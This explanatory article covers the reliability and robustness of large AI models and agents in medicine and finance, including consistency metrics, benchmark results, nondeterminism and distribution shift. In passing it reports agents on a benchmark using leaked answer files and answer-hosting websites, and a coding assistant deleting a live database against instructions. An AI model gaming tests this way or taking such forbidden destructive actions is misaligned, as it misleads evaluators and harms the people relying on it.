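# Robustness and Reliability of Large AI Models: Competition Between Developers and Use in Medicine and Finance

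## What robustness and reliability mean for a large model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model on a very large body of writing and then sells access to it. Hospitals, banks and software companies build their own products on the model, which is why people in the field call it a foundation model. Some of these products only answer questions, while others, called agents, use software tools to take actions such as searching a customer's account, issuing a refund or ordering a blood test.

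Developers mostly describe a model's quality by its accuracy, the share of questions on a fixed test that it answers correctly. Because accuracy is an average, a doctor or bank manager also needs to know whether the model will be right about a particular case when the notes are messy, when someone is trying to cheat, or when the same request is repeated the next day. These properties are called robustness and reliability.

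### The two terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from international standards. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), reliability means that a system does what its users need, "without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions. Robustness is the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance" when circumstances vary.

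For a language model, reliability means how dependably the system does its task over many uses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (the same task gives the same result when repeated), robustness, predictability (the system's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right) and limited harm when it fails. The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 also treats robustness as part of reliability, according to a draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks. Medical researchers sometimes define the terms differently. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, use "reliability" for consistent and dependable output and treat robustness as a separate property, so a medical paper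 can find a model reliable without testing it on changed inputs.

"This model is reliable" is an incomplete statement. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that fits both. Nobody can check the claim that the model underlying a triage assistant is reliable in general, but a hospital could check the claim that the assistant, working from the hospital's own referral letters, puts fewer than one urgent patient in a thousand in the routine queue.

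### A good average that hides the failures

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) compared models' accuracy on medical questions with and without misleading material in the prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of the questions correctly without the misleading material and 29.9% with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell less, from 75.6% to 47.5%. A hospital that chose between the two models by their accuracy without misleading material would have picked the one that was less accurate with it.

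Real patient records contain mistaken notes. If one record in ten had an error that misled Gemini as badly as this, its overall accuracy would fall only modestly, to about 78%, but most of the patients with a faulty record would get a wrong answer. An average can also hide a weak stage of the work. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms) and stronger at naming the final diagnosis.

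Suppose a bank tests two agents on 1,000 past disputes over card payments, and each settles 950 correctly. One always fails on the same 50, all of them in foreign currencies, so the bank can send foreign-currency disputes to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. The other gets any dispute wrong about one time in twenty, with no pattern, so the bank cannot tell which decisions to check, and a customer who submits the same complaint twice may get two different decisions. If this second agent also does worse when customers write "that wasn't me" instead of "unauthorised transaction", it lacks robustness as well as consistency, and its 95% accuracy does not show either fault.

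The closest evidence comes from simulated airline customer service, where Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model they tested.

### Changed inputs and deliberate attack

Some failures occur when the data a model receives in use differ from its training or test data, which engineers call distribution shift. The difference may be innocent, such as a new form, an unusual patient or a contradictory line in the notes. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 reversed a correct clinical judgment in 5 of 40 cases after researchers added contradictory text, while three rival models kept the correct answer in those five.

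Other inputs come from attackers. A user may write a prompt that gets the model to break its own rules (a jailbreak), or a stranger may hide instructions in a document or payment note that the model will read (prompt injection). An attacker keeps searching until something works, so a low error rate among honest users is weak evidence that the model will withstand an attack. Tests of resistance to deception also don't show how a model handles ordinary problems, such as a doctor's incomplete notes. Chang and colleagues found 33 studies of robustness in medical models, but only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in ordinary clinical work. Many of the others tested resistance to deception.

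### Why the same question can get different answers

A model can also fail when nobody has changed the input. To write each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

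p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
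| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The output should then be repeatable, but on commercial services it often is not.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The batch size changes with the load on the server, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), gives this as the main reason nearly all such services vary. Processor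 cores also finish in an unpredictable order, which was a common earlier explanation, but the lab found that a model's ordinary calculations seldom include the kind of addition where that would matter.

The differences are usually too small to notice. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and the rest of the output then follows from a different word. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism and argues that the effect is large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines has more control. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that temperature-zero runs on their own equipment produced identical output. Many customers of the large developers cannot set the temperature at all, because reasoning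 models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally do not allow it.

How much this matters depends on the model and the task. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested each model three times on the same 1,273 questions. One model, JEV, had nearly the same score each time (88.3%, 88.0% and 88.1%), but its answers varied on 24 questions. Across the models, the share of questions with three matching answers ranged from 92.3% to 100%.

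When a model acts as an agent, a one-word difference in its output can change what it does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects accounts marked "active" in one run, and accounts marked "active" or "pending" in another. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small open models the same simulated clinical tasks five times. With the larger model at temperature 0.7, 43 of the 50 tasks led to at least one medical order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the orders differed in the recorded value, the dose or the substance to be measured. In 22, the benchmark gave every run the same failing mark. These models passed fewer than a third of the tasks, and the rates are not evidence of how the leading systems behave. Any test that records only pass or fail could give the same score to runs that differ in this way.

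### Confident error

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that some small models gave the same wrong answer to a clinical question however the researchers phrased it, and calls this "reliable incorrectness". In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce an output with a certain property and then to judge whether the output had it. The models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also reproduced more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This association across ten models does not show that consistency causes errors, but it is a reason to doubt a product in which a model is the only reviewer of its own output.

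Stable answers can also hide real disagreement. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put the same clinical decisions to 12 models ten times each, at temperature 1.0. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, while the physicians on the study's panel were often sharply divided. A doctor who asks such a model twice will often get the same recommendation both times, with no hint that colleagues would disagree. The doctor needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

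### Fifty steps at 99%

Small error rates grow quickly in long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to settle an insurance claim, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent of one another. The chance that all 50 are right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. At 99.9% per step the figure rises to 95%. To complete 99% of claims without an error, the agent would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right, which is one mistake in roughly 5,000.

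Independence is a strong assumption, and real agents can be more or less reliable than it implies. If the errors cluster in a few difficult claims, the agent completes more of the remaining claims without error than the formula predicts. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes would finish about 78% of claims correctly. But a second agent checking the first may miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimates the risk that both will fail.

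### From the developer to the patient or customer

At least one other organisation, the deployer, stands between the company that trains a model and the person affected by its mistakes. The deployer is the hospital, bank or product maker that puts the model to use. Each of these parties can test different things.

| | Can test | Cannot easily test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model itself, at large scale, including its response to attacks | How it works with a particular hospital's records or a bank's procedures |
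| Deployer | The finished product, with its own instructions, data, tools and staff | The training data, the server conditions, changes the developer makes unannounced |
| Patient or customer | One answer about one case, often only afterwards | How often the system fails for other people |

A deployer is responsible for a product whose central part belongs to someone else. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a model runs on a developer's servers, the deployer usually cannot remove the variation caused by batching, even by fixing the random numbers used to pick tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. Pan and colleagues treat evidence about reliability as specific to one exact configuration, so a change to the model, the instructions or the tools means testing the affected parts again. A deployer that is unaware of a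 change won't know that it needs to retest.

Some faults appear only when a model is connected to the deployer's own systems. The clinical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used never sends an agent's orders to the record server. It checks that each order is readable and reports success to the agent. When the researchers sent the orders to the server themselves, it rejected those addressed to one of the destinations the agents had chosen.

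End users mostly discover a failure when it affects them. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Passengers have no practical way to test a chatbot before relying on it.

### When a use is safety-critical

A use is safety-critical if an error in it can cause serious injury, death or large financial loss. The term describes the use rather than the model, because the same model can reword a hospital's appointment reminders and suggest an insulin dose, or draft a bank's newsletter and approve a transfer. Developers build foundation models for general use and sell everyone the same access, so testing the model alone cannot show whether a particular use is safe. NIST calls for the most urgent and thorough risk management when a system could seriously injure or kill someone.

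How reliable a model must be also depends on how much people check its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Human review offers limited protection, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, warns that users tend to trust confident-sounding answers without checking them. It also concludes that no combination of existing methods gives the high reliability that critical fields require, and that developers often cannot show that a given failure will not happen.

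### The claim that developers compete on reliability

With several companies selling very capable models, one might expect developers to now compete on reliability. If so, customers would be choosing models for their reliability, developers would be spending money to improve it, and buyers could find figures to compare the reliability of different products.

Early evidence on reliability is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems became generally more reliable during 2025, which led companies to use many more of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The three companies' best models had similar overall scores but differed a good deal in how well they handled reworded instructions. Similar scores could mean that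 the companies are quickly matching one another's improvements or that none of them is trying very hard, and the scores alone cannot show which.

If developers compete on reliability, a hospital can ask for comparable evidence and choose another supplier if it gets none. If they do not, the hospital has to produce most of the evidence itself, after deciding how rare a dangerous error must be and how many test cases would show that it is that rare. A bank has to do the same work while fraudsters look for weaknesses, and its supervisors will want to know how it checked a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. Who chooses the test also matters in both fields, because a developer, a deployer and a regulator may each be concerned about a different failure.

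## Measuring reliability across repeated runs

Developers usually run an agent only once through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Accuracy from one run cannot show whether the agent is consistent or robust. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, by which they mean limited harm. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The measures do not cover deliberate attacks.

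### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and both are 80% accurate. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, with no pattern to its failures.

The measure that separates them is outcome consistency. If there are T tasks, and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t, then

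C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the sum if the agent always solves it (p_t = 1) or never solves it (p_t = 0), and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1. For agent B, every p_t approaches 0.8 over many runs, so the score approaches (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

With only a few runs, B looks steadier than it is, because a task that it solves 80% of the time will often come out right five times in a row. For K runs per task, the expected score of an agent like B is

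(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

which gives 0.49 for five runs. An agent that passed or failed each task by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 after five runs, although its true score is 0. Scores from a handful of runs are therefore somewhat flattering.

The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the Princeton group first released the study. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the results, the original version gave a task zero if any of its runs disagreed, so the score was the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, an article about that first version, so those figures are not comparable with the current ones.

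Engineers also use two simpler measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs. The other, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent has the same chance p of solving a task on every run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency, long run | 1 | 0.36 |
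| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can check five attempts automatically and keep the one that works, and who would therefore prefer agent B. A company whose agent answers the same refund question for five customers needs all five answers to be right, so pass^k is the better guide. In an early result from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the best agents solved fewer than half of the retail tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*.

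Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency can be high for an agent that fails the same tasks every time, so it only makes sense alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, one agent solved only 12.9% of the tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest of the 15 agents.

### The other eleven measures

Consistency has three more measures. The first is whether the agent takes the same mix of actions in each run, for example four database searches and one refund. The second is whether it takes them in the same order, measured by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. The third is a score based on how much the agent's costs, running times and tool calls vary across runs, relative to their averages. A score of 0.61 means that the standard deviation is about half the average, which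 would make an agent hard to budget for.

One objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well but would not be useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can drop or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. An auditor who must reconstruct why a bank's agent refused a payment would presumably keep the measure of whether the agent takes its actions in the same order each time.

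Robustness is a ratio. The researchers measure accuracy under normal conditions (Acc_0), change something, and measure it again:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_0, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75 (60/80). The Princeton group calculates this ratio separately for faults (a tool times out or returns an error), changes in the environment (a database's field names or date formats change) and reworded instructions. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent that, after a rewording, failed ten tasks it had previously passed and passed ten it had previously failed would still score 1.

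For predictability, the agent states its confidence after each task. Let c_i be the confidence for task i, as a number between 0 and 1, and let y_i be 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not. To measure calibration, the researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of tasks the agent solved:

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

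Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total, and the bars mark averages within the bin. If agent A reported 80% confidence after every task, its calibration would be perfect, but a reviewer could not tell which 20 answers to check. A second measure, discrimination, shows how well confidence separates good answers from bad. It is the share of all pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the solved task had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

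The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination:

P_brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Agent A would score 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84 by reporting 80% for every task. If it reported 100% for the tasks it solved and 0% for the others, it would score 1.

The two safety measures come from a language model that reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity gives each violation a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), averages the weights and subtracts the result from 1. Together they give

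R_safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average weight of a violation)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three parts:

R = (R_consistency + R_robustness + R_predictability) / 3

The consistency part averages outcome, actions and cost, with the two measures of actions together counting as one term. The robustness part averages the three ratios, and the predictability part uses only the Brier score.

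The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaved well in 99% of tasks and did something catastrophic in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and including that figure would raise its overall score. An agent that committed trivial breaches in 4% of tasks would also have a safety score of 0.99. The authors therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard limit on use.

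None of these scores is a failure rate in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate one for general-purpose agents, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks an agent will face. Their scores can be used to compare agents on a given test, but not to predict how often a hospital's own assistant will fail.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

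The newest of the 15 models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The study tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% right. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, looks up bookings and changes or refunds them. A task counts as solved only if the database ends up in the right state.

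The protocol was to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The authors note that this may overestimate reliability, since some agents work best at a higher temperature. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five ways to imitate real typing, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals.
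- A program interfered with 20% of the agents' calls to tools, simulating timeouts, server errors and similar faults.
- Another program changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and renamed some of the tools' settings.

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Many of the more sophisticated ways to estimate confidence require a model's internal probabilities, which these companies do not give customers.

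Both benchmarks needed repairs. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 52.8% of the original set and 71.8% of the reduced set, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Much of its apparent overconfidence probably came from errors in the answer key, because an agent looks overconfident if it solves a task, says so confidently and is then marked wrong.

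On GAIA, agents could access a file that contained the answers, and some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases, agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The group fixed these leaks before producing the final results.

The authors acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work people give to agents. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds the results back to it) for each benchmark. A different scaffold could change the results, and they plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The τ-bench results rest on so few tasks that one more success or failure moves accuracy by almost four percentage points.

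### Large gains in accuracy, smaller ones in reliability

Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest. Overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

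Among the three companies' best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.84 and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the top agent. These overall scores are too close to be much help to a buyer choosing between them.

The individual measures moved in different directions. The table below compares an older and a newer Google model on GAIA, and an older and a newer OpenAI model on τ-bench. The OpenAI figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

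| | Gemini 2.5 Flash (GAIA) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (GAIA) | GPT-5.2 (τ-bench) | GPT-5.5 (τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
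| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and consistency depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to its page on Princeton's *Agent* site. All 15 agents repeated the same mix of actions more reliably than the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. Costs also became harder to predict on the more difficult GAIA questions, where the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions.

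Robustness to reworded instructions differed most between models, with scores on GAIA from 0.66 to 1.00. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a score of 0.69 implies that accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions looked as if an ordinary person had typed them in a hurry. Similar rewording reduced accuracy less on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question may run a completely different web search.

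The models seemed to cope much better with technical faults, and 12 of the 15 averaged at least 0.95. But the test was mild. In the authors' published pseudocode, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten remains after these retries. Since 20% of calls start with a fault, the agent has to deal with an error in roughly one call in fifty. The authors say their changes to the environment cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

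**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's models were the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose confidence was consistently lower than its accuracy on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For example, discrimination fell from 0.77 in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, not far above guessing, even though the newer model's confidence matched its overall accuracy better. The older model's ratings would work better for a hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor, although that model would also give far more wrong answers.

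An agent can get a high Brier score by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence after every task, even though this doesn't distinguish the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. GPT-5.5 was right 79.5% of the time on τ-bench and scored 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by reporting 79.5% confidence every time. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have scored by reporting its own average.

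**Safety.** On τ-bench the judge checked, among other things, whether the agent had verified the customer's identity, made changes nobody had asked for, or charged or refunded the wrong amount. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong amounts remained the most common violation. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of runs, and its violations had an average weight of 0.6, which is above "medium". Multiplying the two gives 0.038, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.962. The average weight of 0.6 fits poorly with the paper's description of most violations as low or moderate in severity, but it comes from fewer than ten runs.

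The judge was GPT-4o, and the authors accept that using a model as a judge "introduces its own reliability concerns". They plan to add safety measures that people have checked. Until then, small differences in safety scores are weak evidence that one model is safer than another. For example, GPT-5.5's compliance was slightly lower than GPT-5.2's (0.936 against 0.949), but the judge could have produced that gap by misreading one or two runs.

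Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have warned of some well-known accidents, including one in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They did not run the measures on that system, so their argument is plausible but untested.

### Whether better models make the measures redundant

The authors argue that raising accuracy is enough to make an agent reliable only if the agent eventually solves every task. Such an agent would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Current agents are well short of this, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

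In their own results, the six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable, which suggests that accuracy and reliability usually improve together. The link is weaker among the less accurate agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average accuracy of 52.8%, scored 0.73 for reliability, but two less accurate agents scored higher. One with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.80, and one with 27.6% scored 0.76.

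The way the overall score is calculated also affects how fast it can rise. Robustness to faults and to changes in the environment makes up two-ninths of the score, and most models are already near the maximum on both, so this part has little room to increase. The Brier score, by contrast, can rise with accuracy even if the agent cannot tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. An agent that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.95 when it is right 95% of the time. The authors designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is not entirely independent of it. The comparison between a steep accuracy line and a flat reliability line is therefore rough. The findings on separate measures, such as the drop in Gemini's discrimination, are firmer.

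Rabanser and colleagues list reasons why they could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, though they settled the list before running any experiments so that the results could not influence it. Accuracy might also become so high that the pattern of failures no longer matters. For agents that work alone where the stakes are high, they think this would take accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are heading there. Finally, slow progress may still be fast enough. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but two years of data are too few to test that forecast.

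The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026. The group had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final version, and the results don't cover models released later.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, approaches reliability from another direction. It asks how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success drops to a given level. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success. If t is the time a person needs and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve has the form

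p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Reading the same curve where p is 0.8 gives the 80% horizon. Both describe the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 80% horizon is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

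| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. This seems to match the Princeton finding that ability is improving faster than dependability, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer term. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

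METR's data also show where a real agent falls between A and B. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That is an outcome consistency of at least 0.67 by the Princeton formula. A user could therefore learn little about any one task from the overall success rate of about 50%, because the real rate for most tasks was close to 0 or 100%.

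Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For GPT-5.2, the two horizons in the table imply a β of about 0.83 for the fitted curve. If the curve kept its shape up to 99% success, the agent would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half.

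## Why performance falls when inputs or models change

A test result describes one version of a model on one collection of cases. Let f be the model, x an input such as a patient's notes, and y the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each pair of input and correct answer occurs. The model's error rate is then

error(f, P) = the chance that f(x) ≠ y when x and y come from P

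A hospital that validates a model in March estimates this figure for the model and patients it has at that time. By November, the patients may be different, which changes P, or the developer may have replaced the model, which changes f. Either change can make the March estimate wrong, even if nobody at the hospital has changed the system.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In these terms, distribution shift means that the joint distribution in use differs from the one in testing:

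P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

*Causality matters in medical imaging* defines the mismatch between training and test data in the same way, and gives different groups of patients and inconsistent ways of taking the images as typical causes. Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, use these factors to separate three types of shift:

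| | What changes | In medicine | In finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | A hospital orders fewer of the blood tests that the model relies on | Customers start paying with new mobile wallets |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of cases with each correct answer | A clinic sees fewer people who have the disease | A bank blocks one kind of fraud, so fraud becomes rarer |
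| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right answer for the same input | A cough and fever that usually meant flu come to mean COVID-19 | Fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers |

The blood-test example comes from *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions both the wallets and the fraudsters' new methods.

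Real changes often combine the three. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that an unmeasured factor can alter both the mix of patients and the link between their symptoms and their illness. A change in record-keeping can also make predictions worse. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on all the other years. The results fell into two groups, before and after the hospital moved from a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes to one of about 68,000. The move coincided with worse predictions, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories to soften the effect.

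### How prevalence changes what an alarm means

Label shift can make a test much less useful while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who have a disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the people who do not). Its positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who are ill. If π is the prevalence of the disease, then

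PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

For 1,000 patients this gives:

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| PPV | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A specialist clinic might see the first set of patients and a general practice the second. About five in six alarms at the general practice are false, so the staff may start to ignore alarms. To bring the PPV back to 69%, the test would have to flag only 8 healthy people instead of 98, which requires a specificity of about 99.2%.

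A deployer who knows the new prevalence can calculate the new PPV in advance if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between hospitals. If sepsis mostly follows pneumonia at one hospital and surgery at another, a model may detect a different share of cases at each.

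### The Epic sepsis model

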